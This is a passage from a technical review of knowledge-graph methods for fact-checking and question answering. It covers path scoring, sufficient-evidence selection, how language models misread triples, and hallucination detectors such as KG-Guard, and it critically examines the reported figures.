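2. A language model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, rewrites each article as a plain paragraph, and another program replaces the pronouns with names.
3. Two extraction programs turn the paragraph into triples that use Wikidata's relations.
4. If they find fewer than two triples for every three sentences, the language model extracts more, and may invent new relation names.

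This produced 160,452 triples for 3,238 entities. The system removed duplicates and triples that broke Wikidata's type rules, then added the rest to the graph. Two experts checked 100 triples that used Wikidata's relations and 100 that used new ones, and judged 86% and 89% correct, respectively.

Qudus and colleagues then ran ten existing path-based and related methods on the original and the enlarged graph. The largest gain was for COPAAL, which scores claims by the paths between their entities:

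| Graph | COPAAL's AUROC on the FAVEL-DS dataset |
|---|---|
| Wikidata alone | 0.510 |
| With triples from the extraction programs | 0.722 |
| With triples from the language model | 0.740 |
| With both | 0.749 |

COPAAL improved from chance level to moderately useful, and either source of triples alone provided most of the gain. About half of the language model's triples used relation names that Wikidata doesn't have, so a path can help even when its relations don't fit the schema. The gain was much smaller on another dataset, BPDP, where COPAAL's score rose from 0.531 to 0.552.

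It is less clear that better paths caused the improvement. The system extracts triples about the entities in the test claims, so some of the new triples may state the claim itself. In those cases the method is in effect checking the claim against text. The experiments don't separate these cases from those where the new triples create multi-step paths.

The added triples mostly raised the scores of true claims and had less effect on false ones. This makes sense because encyclopedias record where people were born but seldom rule out other places. The study couldn't test Knowledge Linker, KL-REL or Knowledge Stream because the available software did not scale to Wikidata.

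### Checking medical answers with one path per claim

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, from November 2025, applies path scoring to long answers written by language models. Its system, FAITH, uses GPT-4o to split an answer into triples and matches their entities to UMLS, the collection of medical concepts described earlier. It then scores the shortest path between the two entities in each triple. The answer's score is the average over its claims.

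The formula is a variation on KL-REL. It measures how central an entity is with PageRank, which also accounts for how well connected the entity's neighbours are. It then multiplies the result by the average similarity in wording between the path's relations and the claim's relation. The similarity is meant to separate relations such as *indication* and *contraindication*, which MedRAGChecker's BioPortal score did not distinguish. A negative similarity is supposed to signal a contradiction. However, embeddings often place opposites close together because they occur in similar contexts, so this step probably would not catch contraindications reliably.

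FAITH also chooses its path before it applies the score. The paper defines length as the number of relations and cites Ciampaglia and colleagues to justify using the shortest path, but their shortest path is the one with the lowest sum of log degrees. In the library example, FAITH would select the path through Europe and give it a low score, without scoring the path through Ada Holm.

Even so, FAITH's scores agreed fairly well with clinicians' judgements. Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to 16 questions, with each answer written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or the official source. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with their ratings, the highest of any method compared, including Knowledge Linker and KL-REL. The sample was small, with at most 48 different answers. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, that claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of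 the time.

The results depend on how complete and accurate the graph is. Deleting a random 20% of its entities made FAITH worse, as did adding 20% false links. FAITH leaves out any claim whose entities it can't match, which avoids treating missing information as an error. But an answer with one well-supported claim and nine unmatched ones could get a high score, so a user would need to see how many claims the system checked.

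### S-Path-RAG: many candidate paths

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S-Path-RAG*, use path search for question answering, not fact-checking. Their system gives every triple a cost based on the graph's structure, the similarity of the two entities and the type of relation. It ranks each path by its total cost and by how well it matches the question. Three searches supply the candidates:

- a search for the paths with the lowest total cost
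- a *beam search*, which extends only the most promising partial paths at each step
- random walks from the entities in the question

Paths have at most three or four steps. A trained scorer and a separate verifier then weight the candidate paths. The system turns the paths into vectors instead of text and feeds these into the language model's internal layers. If the model's confidence in its answer is low, it generates a description of what is missing, and the system updates the graph and searches again.

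Fu and colleagues measured the share of questions for which each search found at least one correct path. WebQSP has questions that take up to two hops, and CWQ has questions that take up to four:

| Search | WebQSP | CWQ | Paths retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 76.4% | 79.2% | 48 |
| Beam search | 82.7% | 83.5% | 52 |
| Lowest-cost paths | 88.3% | 85.9% | 45 |
| All three, with the full ranking | 95.7% | 95.7% | 56 |

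Lowest-cost paths were the best single method, but they missed the correct path for more than one question in ten. Random walks were the weakest method alone, but in a separate test on CWQ, removing them lowered the answer score (F1) the most, from 78.2 to 74.9. Random walks probably find paths that the other two searches rank too low.

Removing other parts also lowered the score. On WebQSP, F1 fell from 78.2 to 74.1 without the verifier, and to 72.4 without feeding paths in as vectors. The results for CWQ are harder to interpret, because the full system's F1 is 75.2 in the main comparison but 78.2 in the appendix, a gap as large as many of the effects reported in the appendix.

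The system used a median of 284 tokens per question, fewer than two of the three systems it was compared with. GNN-RAG, which also retrieves paths, used 207. A fact-checker that uses a language model through a commercial API could not copy the vector method because it has no access to the model's layers, so it would have to write the paths out as text.

In 28% of 200 failures that Fu and colleagues examined, the system had scored a plausible but incorrect path too highly. The same problem appears in one of their success stories, where the question was which screenwriter of the film *Argo* was born in a city that hosted the 1976 Summer Olympics. The system first suggests Boston, finds that Boston did not host the Games, and switches to a path from the film through the screenwriter Chris Terrio to New York City. Its confidence rises to 0.83, and the paper counts the answer as correct, although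 the 1976 Games were in Montreal.

### A path that connects and a path that entails

The *Argo* path connects the right kinds of entities but leaves out a condition in the question. A path *entails* a claim only if its triples, read in the right order and direction, make the claim true. For the library, the path must have the form *architect*, *birthPlace*, *country*. The path through Europe connects the same two entities but entails nothing about anyone's birth.

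Researchers who train path retrievers for question answering often run into this problem because they tend to treat any path to the right answer as a good one. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of someone's sibling. If both siblings have the same nationality, the shortest path, *nationality*, reaches the right answer in one step, but the correct path is *sibling* followed by *nationality*. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about which countries border Spain. A path through the euro leads to Portugal, which does border Spain, but sharing a currency doesn't show that.

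Gao and colleagues address this by penalising a path according to the share of wrong answers it reaches. The euro path also leads from Spain to Finland and many other countries that don't border Spain, so it would get a large penalty. Training on many questions then helps the system prefer the path that matches the question's wording. Their method improved F1 by at least 2.6% over methods that learn from answers alone. Fact-checking has no list of correct answers for each claim, but a system could apply a similar test. A path from the library through Europe leads to every European country, whereas the path through its architect's birthplace leads to only one.

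Some claims need more than one path. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* describes a question about rocket engines that burn liquid oxygen and have a chamber pressure below a given value. The shortest path from liquid oxygen to an engine does not include the chamber pressure. Likewise, if the library claim said that the architect was born in Norway *before 1930*, her date of birth would not be on the path to Norway.

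*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) introduces a dataset of 32,099 questions that lists the exact triples each one requires. About 70% of the test questions name two or more entities, all of which are needed to find the answer, so the evidence for these questions is a branching set of triples instead of a single chain. Retrievers trained on the exact triples did better than those trained on shortest paths.

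A more direct way to test entailment is to follow only relations specified in advance. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025), another question-answering system, follows relation sequences that a language model proposes, and also searches for shortest paths to the model's candidate answers. Following *architect*, *birthPlace* and *country* from the library would never lead through Europe, but it could miss evidence if the graph recorded Holm's country of birth directly under another relation.

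Choosing which relations to follow is hard. Kim and colleagues' baseline for FactKG predicts which relations a claim involves and how many hops to follow, then looks for a matching path to another entity in the claim. It scored 77.65% overall but only 68.84% on multi-hop claims, slightly below the 70.06% BERT scored on them without evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest that the baseline retrieved too many wrong paths when the claim didn't name the intermediate entities.

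### Negated claims

Path search works least well for claims that deny a connection. For example, if *The architect of the Riverside Library was not born in Norway* is true, there should be no path of the form *architect*, *birthPlace*, *country* from the library to Norway. But the graph would also lack that path if it were incomplete. Knowledge Linker can't handle the claim at all, because it ignores relations and therefore gives the claim and its opposite the same score.

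Positive evidence for a negated claim usually involves an entity that the claim doesn't name. If the graph shows that Holm was born in Stockholm, a city in Sweden, a verifier can reasonably conclude that she wasn't born in Norway. A search for paths between the library and Norway would not look for Stockholm, so the system has to follow relations from the library without a fixed endpoint.

FactKG's labels work in a similar way. Kim and colleagues give the example "AIDAstella was built by a company, not in Papenburg". They label it as supported if the graph has a company that built the ship and a location for that company other than Papenburg. This rule works for birthplaces because a person has only one. But a company can have several locations, and if one is Papenburg and another is not, both the negated claim and its opposite count as supported.

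Opsahl's experiments with BERT show how much a search limited to connections between named entities can miss. On FactKG's negated claims, BERT scored 64.23% with no evidence and 74.58% with only the triples that directly join two entities in the claim. It scored 92.54% with every triple within one hop of those entities, probably because these triples include the places and people that the claim should have named.

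## Choosing facts that suffice instead of facts that look relevant

A path search finds triples that connect the entities in a claim. Many systems use a simpler method, scoring the triples near those entities by how relevant they look and keeping the highest-scoring ones. *DARE* does a version of this by prompting the model to rank the neighbouring triples by relevance to the claim and keep the top k. The weakness of most such rankings is that a triple's score doesn't depend on which other triples the system keeps.

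Suppose a system has room for three triples about the library claim. The triple (Riverside Library, architecturalStyle, Modernism) mentions the library and has a relation that resembles "architect", while (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Bergen) mentions neither the library nor Norway. A ranking by similarity could easily keep the first and drop the second. The verifier might then have triples giving the library's architect and Bergen's country, but none connecting the architect to Bergen.

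Evidence is *sufficient* if the verdict follows from it without outside knowledge. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) distinguishes sufficiency from the truth of the claim, because the available evidence may not settle a true claim.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, apply the idea to text by looking for the smallest set of sentences that fully supports a claim. A language model judges whether each sentence supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, and the system combines partly supporting sentences until a combination supports the claim fully. On claims from Wikipedia, the chosen set exactly matched one chosen by a human annotator 64.0% of the time, compared with 45.6% when the same model picked the sentences in a single step. Li, Chen and colleagues consider the method too slow in the worst case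 for a production system, because the number of combinations can grow very quickly. They also do not address contradicting evidence.

A graph should make it easier to test whether facts suffice, because software can follow the graph's named relations. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Less but Sufficient*, but for question answering rather than fact-checking, so their results are only indirect evidence about claims.

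### How the selector finds a sufficient set

One of their examples is the question "who did vladimir lenin marry?" The graph is Freebase, a large knowledge graph that stores each marriage as an unnamed record linked to both partners. The system receives Lenin as its starting entity and then works in five steps:

1. It removes Lenin's name from the question and uses embeddings to find the ten most similar training questions. Each of these comes with an *annotated chain*, the sequence of relations that leads to its answer.
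2. Each of the ten questions votes for its own chain, with closer matches counting for more. The chain *spouse_s*, *spouse* gets 89% of the vote. Its first relation leads from a person to a marriage record, and its second leads from the record to a partner.
3. A *selector* follows this chain from Lenin and reaches Nadezhda Krupskaya, the *derived answer*. It keeps the triples on the path and the other triples about the marriage record. If enough of the voters share a condition, such as "male" in questions about brothers, it applies the condition and keeps the triples needed to test it.
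4. A *derivability check* tests whether an answer follows from the selected triples. It passes if the chain won at least 60% of the vote, the triples are enough to test every condition, and at least one answer meets them all.
5. A *gate*, which is a fixed decision rule, chooses what to return. On WebQSP, the *routing gate* returns the derived answer if the check passes or if there are at most 20 derived answers. Otherwise, a language model reads the selected triples and answers. A stricter *precision gate* returns the derived answer only if the check passes with exactly one answer, and otherwise returns nothing.

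The Lenin question passes both gates, so the system can answer it without a language model.

A separate *consistency check* looks for conflicts among the selected triples. For each triple, it searches for another path between the same two entities and compares the relations they imply. For example, a triple that lists Maria as Sam's sister conflicts with one that lists Sam as her parent. For CLUTRR, a set of computer-generated family stories, the check uses written rules about kinship. For other graphs, it follows random paths and counts which relations usually connect their endpoints. It also flags a second value for any relation that almost always has only one, such as a person's place of birth. In the experiments on contradictions, the system does not answer when this check finds a conflict.

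### Fifteen selected triples against a hundred ranked ones

Jwa and colleagues measured the effect of selection alone by giving seven open models the same WebQSP questions and the same prompt, varying only how the triples were chosen. The models have 3 to 32 billion parameters and answered without a reasoning phase. An answer is an *exact match* if it lists every correct entity and no others, and a *hit* if it lists at least one correct entity. The selector's compact set averaged 14.7 triples.

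| How the triples were chosen | Exact match | Hit | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every triple within one hop, up to 300 | 24.8% | 51.6% | 6,557 |
| Most similar to the question, with as many triples as the compact set | 21.6% | 46.9% | 424 |
| KAPING: up to ten similar triples that include the question's entity | 28.5% | 52.6% | 311 |
| Think-on-Graph: a language model explores the graph step by step | 29.0% | 63.3% | 5,676 |
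| RoG: a fine-tuned model plans which relations to follow | 37.5% | 76.6% | 516 |
| SubgraphRAG: the 100 triples that a trained scorer ranks highest | 43.9% | 78.6% | 2,139 |
| Compact set from the selector | 54.1% | 77.0% | 414 |
| The test question's own annotated chain, for reference | 64.6% | 87.1% | 425 |

The first row averages six models, because some neighbourhoods were too long for the seventh. The rows for published systems use only the triples those systems choose, so they don't measure the full systems. Think-on-Graph's token count covers all its calls to the model.

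The similarity-ranked set was as small as the compact set but scored less than half as well. On WebQSP it also scored slightly lower, by three points, than the whole one-hop neighbourhood, which used 15 times as many tokens, though these two averages cover slightly different models. The gap is much larger on two sets of template-written questions, where both averages cover all seven models. Similarity ranking scored 33.0% against 50.2% for the neighbourhood on PathQuestion, which asks about people, and 26.0% against 47.3% on MetaQA, which asks about films. A short context saves tokens, but this is of little use if the ranking drops a triple that the answer depends on.

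The results on CLUTRR, a set of questions about how two people are related, support this explanation. The similarity-ranked facts were sufficient for only 47.9% of the questions. On the questions where they were sufficient, every model scored within 0.6 points of its result with the compact set.

KAPING shows that a small set of triples chosen by similarity to the question sometimes works better than all the triples around the question's entity. It considers only triples that include that entity, which suits WebQSP because about two-thirds of its questions need a single hop. On PathQuestion, whose questions take two or three hops, it scored just 19.0%.

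SubgraphRAG makes more use of the graph's structure. In *Simple Is Effective*, Li, Miao and Li (2024) trained a small neural network to score each triple from embeddings of the question and the triple, and from the distance between the triple's entities and the question's. They used the shortest paths from questions to answers as training examples. On WebQSP's two-hop questions, the 100 triples SubgraphRAG kept included 88.1% of the correct answers on average, compared with 25.3% for 100 triples ranked by similarity alone. On one-hop questions, the two methods were nearly level, at 97.7% and 94.3%. So a ranking that scores triples one at a time can still find most multi-hop answers if it uses each triple's position in the graph.

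In the comparison by Jwa and colleagues, SubgraphRAG's 100 triples included every correct answer for 84.6% of WebQSP questions, compared with 72.9% for the compact selector's set. The compact set still led by ten points on exact match, probably because models reading the longer list often included wrong entities in their answers or missed correct ones. Cutting SubgraphRAG's ranking to the size of the compact set lowered its exact match to 34.6%.

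These scores also depend on the quality of the benchmark's answers. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, a 2025 audit, examined 100 WebQSP examples and judged only 52% of the answers correct. It found a similar rate, 49.33%, for CWQ, the harder benchmark that extends WebQSP. Every method in the table is scored against the same answers, but the selector copies chains from the benchmark's own annotations, so it may gain some points by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

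### Harder questions and stronger models

The compact set did much less well outside WebQSP's simple questions, and with stronger models. This table gives exact match for the selector's compact set and SubgraphRAG's 100 triples:

| Model reading the triples | WebQSP, compact | WebQSP, SubgraphRAG | CWQ, compact | CWQ, SubgraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 54.1% | 43.9% | 27.3% | 27.0% |
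| The same models, with chains learned without annotations | 47.4% | 43.9% | 22.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 62.7% | 57.9% | 41.3% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 64.4% | 65.0% | 43.6% | 51.2% |

On CWQ, the compact set only tied with SubgraphRAG's larger set for the open models, though it used about a quarter of the tokens. GPT-5 did better with the larger set, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored 5.7 points higher with it. On WebQSP, GPT-5 with reasoning scored about the same with either set.

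One likely reason is that the selector commits to a single chain. For 18% of CWQ questions, it could not follow any of the proposed chains in the graph, so the compact set was empty. A strong model can sometimes work out the answer from 100 loosely relevant triples, but an empty set gives it no facts to use. Li, Miao and Li's SubgraphRAG experiments also suggest that strong models can make use of larger sets. GPT-4o-mini's hits on CWQ rose from 62.0% to 65.0% when it read 500 triples instead of 100, whereas Llama 3.1 8B became significantly worse with more triples. Canedo similarly found that strong models could handle up to 200 triples as long as the answer path was among them. For such models, the main benefit of a compact set may be lower token use.

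Most of the gain on WebQSP also depends on annotated chains, which are expensive to produce. When Jwa and colleagues replaced them with the shortest paths between training questions and their answers, the lead over SubgraphRAG on WebQSP fell from 10.2 points to about 3.5, and the compact set fell well behind on CWQ (second row of the table).

There is also little evidence that the method can handle new kinds of questions. About 95% of WebQSP's test questions have a chain that also appears in the training data. The check passed only four of the 63 questions that needed a new chain, and all four derived answers were wrong.

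A system could use the compact set when the routing gate passes and SubgraphRAG's triples otherwise. On WebQSP, this raised the open models' average only from 54.1% to 54.3%. The average rose to 59.1% when the system instead returned the derived answer directly if the gate passed and gave the model the compact set if it didn't. On questions held back for a final test, this approach raised the four smaller models' scores by 4.7 to 9.3 points but made little difference to the three largest.

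### A derivation can answer the wrong question

The derivability check tests whether the predicted relations lead to an answer, but it can't detect whether they are the relations the question asks about. On WebQSP, 45.6% of test questions passed the check, and the derived answer was right for 78.7% of those. On CWQ, 11.8% passed, and the derived answer was right for only 52.0% of those.

Of the 158 wrong answers that passed the check on WebQSP, 55 came from a chain that didn't match the question's annotation. Another 63 came from a correct chain but included too many entities because the system ignored a condition. In 38 of those 63, the missing condition concerned dates or order, which the system couldn't test because its copy of the graph had no dates. The earlier claim about an architect born in Norway *before 1930* could also pass without its date being tested.

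The precision gate is much more reliable, but it answers few questions. Jwa and colleagues fixed the rules of the final test in advance. In that test, the gate answered 17.6% of the WebQSP questions, getting 79 of 88 right, and 4.9% of the CWQ questions, getting 70 of 73 right. A fact-checker could use a similar rule to settle a few straightforward claims and leave the rest to a language model or a person.

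### False facts in the graph

An answer can follow from false triples. The consistency check should help detect them, and the version without written rules caught 83% to 100% of the contradictions that Jwa and colleagues inserted into compact sets. However, most of those contradictions created the second path that the check requires. In the unaltered compact sets for WebQSP and CWQ, only 2.5% of the 17,881 mentions of facts between named entities had a second path.

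A compact set has few second paths between entities because the selector leaves out triples that aren't needed for the answer, including those that might expose an error. Suppose the graph wrongly gives Ada Holm's birthplace as Stockholm. The selected triples would lead from the library to Sweden, with only one path between Holm and Stockholm. A triple about her Norwegian school might raise doubts about the birthplace, but the selector would leave it out because the answer doesn't depend on it.

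Adding more triples doesn't solve the problem. Of SubgraphRAG's 100-triple sets for WebQSP, 92.7% had at least one fact with a second path. But when the researchers added a reversed fact to such sets, the check flagged only 1.2% of them, the same share as without the false fact. The check also raised many false alarms in the compact sets, where it flagged 27.6% of the mentions that had a second path and no confirmed error. On errors already in Freebase, it distinguished false facts from true ones no better than chance.

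A harder test was to plant a false fact in the graph before the selector ran. In this version, Jwa and colleagues changed one triple that the selector would otherwise have used:

| Benchmark | What they changed | Wrong answer, undetected | Conflict flagged after the derivability check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | The relation | 97.9% | 2.0% |
| PathQuestion | The object | 41.1% | 0.0% |
| WebQSP | The object | 43.1% | 0.2% |

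The checks flagged almost none of the false facts on PathQuestion and WebQSP, so better checking does not explain the lower rates of undetected wrong answers there. In most cases that did not end in an undetected wrong answer, the selector ignored the changed triple, could no longer derive an answer, or still reached the right one.

But on WebQSP, the check flagged 96.4% of cases when the researchers instead left the true triple in place and added a second value for a relation that should have only one. Like the limit of one birthplace per person described earlier, this check works only when both values are in the graph. A fact-checker that relies on a compact set needs another source to catch a false value that has replaced the true one.

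### From questions to claims

A claim already states an answer, so a fact-checker could derive its own and compare the two. For the library claim, it would ask which country the architect was born in and follow *architect*, *birthPlace* and *country* from the library, without using Norway to guide the search. There are three possible results:

- If the chain leads to Norway, the claim is supported.
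- If it leads to Sweden, the claim is refuted, provided that the library had only one architect and the graph's facts are correct.
- If it leads nowhere, there is not enough information.

This approach would distinguish missing evidence from evidence against the claim, which a search for paths to Norway can't do. It hasn't been tested in fact-checking, and FactKG couldn't fully test it because the dataset has no third verdict for missing evidence. The selector receives the correct starting entity, so it avoids the linking errors a fact-checker would face.

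A set of facts that is enough to answer a question may be too small to check a claim. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a question about which instrument is played by both Francis Lickerish and Yehonatan Geffen's child, Aviv Geffen. The triple stating that Lickerish plays the guitar is enough to answer it. But to check the claim that Yehonatan Geffen's child plays the same instrument as Lickerish, the verifier also needs the triples stating that Aviv is Yehonatan's child and that Aviv plays the guitar. A selector for fact-checking would have to cover every part of the claim, including parts that don't change the answer to a related question.

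Fact-checkers would also need a way to predict the relations. Researchers could probably extract training chains from FactKG's claims, which come from known triples, but AVeriTeC's claims come from the news and have no annotated chains.

Work on text suggests that such annotations may not be essential. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes CERTIFY, a question-answering system that uses a language model to break a question into the facts it requires. The system searches for each fact in turn, using earlier answers in later searches, and tries to confirm that each passage is about the right entity. Software then checks whether the accepted facts lead to an answer and removes any passage that isn't needed. If a fact is missing, the system reports which one instead of answering. CERTIFY worked about as well when the model produced the breakdown from the question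 alone as when the benchmark supplied it.

CERTIFY's results show that choosing a sufficient set can help with text as well as with graphs. When Qwen3-8B read CERTIFY's minimal set and its derivation, 80.0% of its answers were correct, compared with 56.7% when it read every passage the system had retrieved. In a separate comparison without the derivations, 74.0% of answers were correct with the minimal set and 21.8% with the same number of passages from an ordinary search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, improved from 73.5% with every passage to 89.5% with the minimal set and derivation. These figures cover only questions that CERTIFY answered rather than declined, so they favour its method of selection. CERTIFY also needed about 17 to 22 model calls per question on the two main benchmarks.

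Zhang and Sun also deleted the evidence for one required fact from the collection and asked the same questions again. CERTIFY still answered about 8% of them. Fact-checking needs a similar test, in which removing a needed triple changes the correct verdict to "not enough information." *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) did this with text by removing parts of the evidence and comparing how models and people judged what was left. Training on such examples made the models better at recognizing insufficient evidence and at giving correct verdicts.

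However, a good selector would not fix every wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 supported or refuted claims that their text-based system had labelled "not enough information" and found that the verifier had received complete evidence for 33 of them.

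## How models misread graph evidence or answer from memory

A verifier can have complete evidence and still give the wrong verdict, as in those 33 cases. With triples, this can happen in several ways:

| Mistake | Triples in the prompt | What the verifier concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses a relation | (Ada Holm, teacher, Lars Dahl), meaning that Dahl taught her | Holm taught Dahl |
| Joins the wrong triples | (Riverside Library, architect, Ada Holm) and (Lars Dahl, birthPlace, Oslo) | The library's architect was born in Oslo |
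| Answers from memory | (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Stockholm) | She was born in Norway, as the model learned in training |
| Cites a triple that doesn't support the verdict | All three triples about the library | The claim is supported, citing only (Bergen, country, Norway) |

The direction of a relation is easy to misread because a triple shows it only by word order. For example, (Ada Holm, teacher, Lars Dahl) could mean that Dahl taught Holm or that Holm taught Dahl. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023) tests models on triples with the usual meaning of a relation and with the reverse meaning. It argues that the reverse is harder because training data mostly contains the usual meaning. *Mind the Labels* (2022), which examines sentences that models write from triples, treats swapped direction as a separate type of error. It also has a category for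 unclear relation names, which are a fault in the graph rather than the model.

Readable relation names seem to help with simple questions. Canedo wrote the same triples in seven formats, and on one-hop questions the formats that gave relations readable names scored higher. The best and worst formats differed by 0.234 F1 on one-hop questions but by only 0.036 on three-hop questions.

*Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model failing to join triples. The model was asked for a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. One triple listed PLS Inc as the sponsor of MarketMakers, and another listed MarketMakers as a business conference. The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo, which PLS Inc also sponsors, because the name sounded like a business event.

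Answering from memory is harder to detect, because the answer is often right. In Canedo's test with triples for another question, models that could also use their own knowledge scored 0.231, compared with 0.299 when they had no triples and relied on memory alone. Two of the six models scored no lower with the wrong triples. A verifier that behaved this way could give correct verdicts about famous people whatever the graph contained.

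Citations don't solve the problem, because a model can cite evidence more faithfully without answering better. When Canedo prompted the models to list their evidence before answering, the score for faithful evidence rose by 0.028 but answer F1 fell by 0.021. Both changes are small.

### What the detection studies count

Three studies have tried to detect such failures automatically, all in question answering over graphs and not in fact-checking. Li, Han and colleagues looked for signs inside the model. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, trained a detector that needs only the graph and the answer, while Zhu and colleagues combined both kinds of information. They also count different things as hallucinations:

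| Study | What it judges | What counts as a hallucination | If retrieval missed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Han and colleagues | The whole answer | No exact match, and a word-overlap F1 below 0.3 | The design rules this out |
| Sawczyn and colleagues | Each entity returned | Any entity that isn't among the reference answers | Every entity returned counts |
| Zhu and colleagues | The full response, including its reasoning | At least one statement that the facts or the retrieved triples contradict or don't support | It counts if the response makes such a statement |

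### Attention to the shortest path

Li, Han and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B one-hop film questions from MetaQA, each with 20 triples. The triples always included the shortest paths from the entities in the question to the correct answers, so wrong answers were not due to failed retrieval.

Their first measure uses *attention*, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A model calculates these weights separately in many units, called heads, in each of its layers. The Path Reliance Degree is

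PRD = average of (α_path − α_other)

where α_path is the share of attention from an answer token to the shortest-path triples, and α_other is the share to all other tokens. The average covers every layer, head and answer token, and the result can range from −1 to 1.

The second measure, the Semantic Alignment Score, compares the answer with the evidence inside the model:

SAS = (1/T) Σ max cos(h_t, g_i)

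Here h_t is the model's internal vector for answer token t, taken from one of the model's top layers, and g_i is the model's vector for triple i. The triples are those on the shortest paths plus some of their neighbours. For each of the T answer tokens, the score uses only the similarity between that token's vector and the closest triple's vector.

The researchers split 5,000 answers at the median of each measure:

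| Attention to the path (PRD) | Match with the triples (SAS) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% |
| High | High | 9.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% |

A poor match (low SAS) was a clearer sign of hallucination than heavy attention to the shortest path (high PRD). Hallucinated and correct answers differed by 0.60 standard deviations on SAS but only 0.18 on PRD. In the paper's table, more attention to the path went with more hallucinations when the match was good and fewer when it was poor. The table therefore doesn't support, as a general rule, the paper's conclusion that models rely too heavily on the shortest path.

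The conclusion is also odd for one-hop questions. If the question is which genre *Titanic* belongs to, the shortest path is the triple that gives its genre. A model *should* attend to that triple, and there are no intermediate steps to skip. Even the "low" groups had an average PRD above 0.70, so on average more than 70% of their attention went to the path.

None of this establishes a cause. A question with many correct answers has more shortest-path triples, which could raise PRD, and it may also be harder to answer. To test whether attention causes the errors, researchers would have to change attention directly while keeping the question and triples the same. The paper also treats a low SAS as a failure in the feed-forward layers, which are often associated with stored knowledge. But the vectors used to calculate SAS combine the outputs of those layers and attention, so the score can't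 separate the two.

Li, Han and colleagues then trained a detector, GGA, on 37,500 examples. These are its AUROC scores, where guessing gets 0.5:

| Information used | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PRD only | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| SAS only | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| PRD, SAS and surface features | 0.833 | 0.851 |
| Best of six baselines | 0.691 | 0.504 |

Most of the improvement came from surface features, such as the answer's length and number of commas. The study doesn't report how well these features would do alone. On Llama-2-7B, the two internal measures together did worse than the best baseline.

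The baselines were also weak. They had no comparable training, and according to the paper's appendix, several compared the answer with the question instead of the triples. One of these checked whether the answer contradicted the question, which makes little sense.

A more basic problem in practice is that the detector needs the correct answer to find the shortest paths, and a system that had the correct answer wouldn't need the detector. A fact-checker could calculate something similar, since a claim names both ends of its path, as with the library and Norway. But it would be measuring attention to a path that may not support the claim.

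### KG-Guard

KG-Guard checks each entity in an answer without access to the model that wrote the answer. Its inputs are the question, the retrieved part of the graph, the entities named in the question and the entities returned as answers. It adds a node for the question to the graph and links that node to the question's entities. A small graph neural network then passes information between neighbouring nodes, and a classifier labels each returned entity as correct or hallucinated. The network has about 2.5 million trainable parameters, plus a fixed text encoder, and makes no calls to a language model.

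Sawczyn and colleagues tested it on WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG, a Polish dataset based on Wikidata. Llama-4-Scout wrote the answers. The scores are F1 for finding hallucinated entities:

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| KG-Guard with the question only, no graph | 70.8 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same labels | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which samples ten more answers | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
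| GPT-5-mini, shown the graph and the answer's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Flag every entity | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

On CWQ and PUGG, about 72% of the returned entities count as hallucinated, so flagging every entity gives almost as high an F1 score as the best detectors. KG-Guard's advantage on CWQ is clearer in the area under the precision-recall curve, at 94.2 against 71.7. F1 is more informative on WebQSP, where only 49% of entities count as hallucinated. KG-Guard leads by a wide margin there, and using the graph adds 11 points over using the question alone.

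When GPT-5-mini judged answers on WebQSP, 85% of the entities it flagged were wrong, but it caught only 45% of the wrong ones. Its ranking changed when the answers came from G-Retriever, a different question-answering system. It judged those more accurately than KG-Guard did on all three datasets. KG-Guard also has to be retrained for each combination of model and retriever.

Many of these "hallucinations" are retrieval failures. The retrieved graph contained a correct answer for only 63.0% of WebQSP's test questions, 39.9% of CWQ's and 47.7% of PUGG's. For the remaining questions, anything the model returned was wrong by definition. Even when the graph contained at least one correct answer, between 38.7% and 42.5% of the returned entities were wrong. These error rates come closer to measuring misreading, but they probably overstate it, because the graph could include the answer without the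 triples that lead to it, and the audit described earlier found many mistakes in WebQSP's own answers.

Sawczyn and colleagues also told Llama-4-Scout which of its answers KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again up to five times. The share of questions with an exactly correct set of answers rose by about 17 points on each dataset, for example from 51.1% to 68.8% on CWQ.

Part of this gain may come from how the score treats withdrawn answers. By the paper's figures, the graph contained a correct answer for only about 57% of the CWQ questions that the model initially answered, and the retries used the same graph. The score could therefore exceed 57% only if it excluded questions on which the model withdrew its answer, or counted those withdrawals as correct. Withdrawing a wrong answer is useful, but it isn't the same as finding the right one. The study also didn't test retries without the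 flags.

### LUCID

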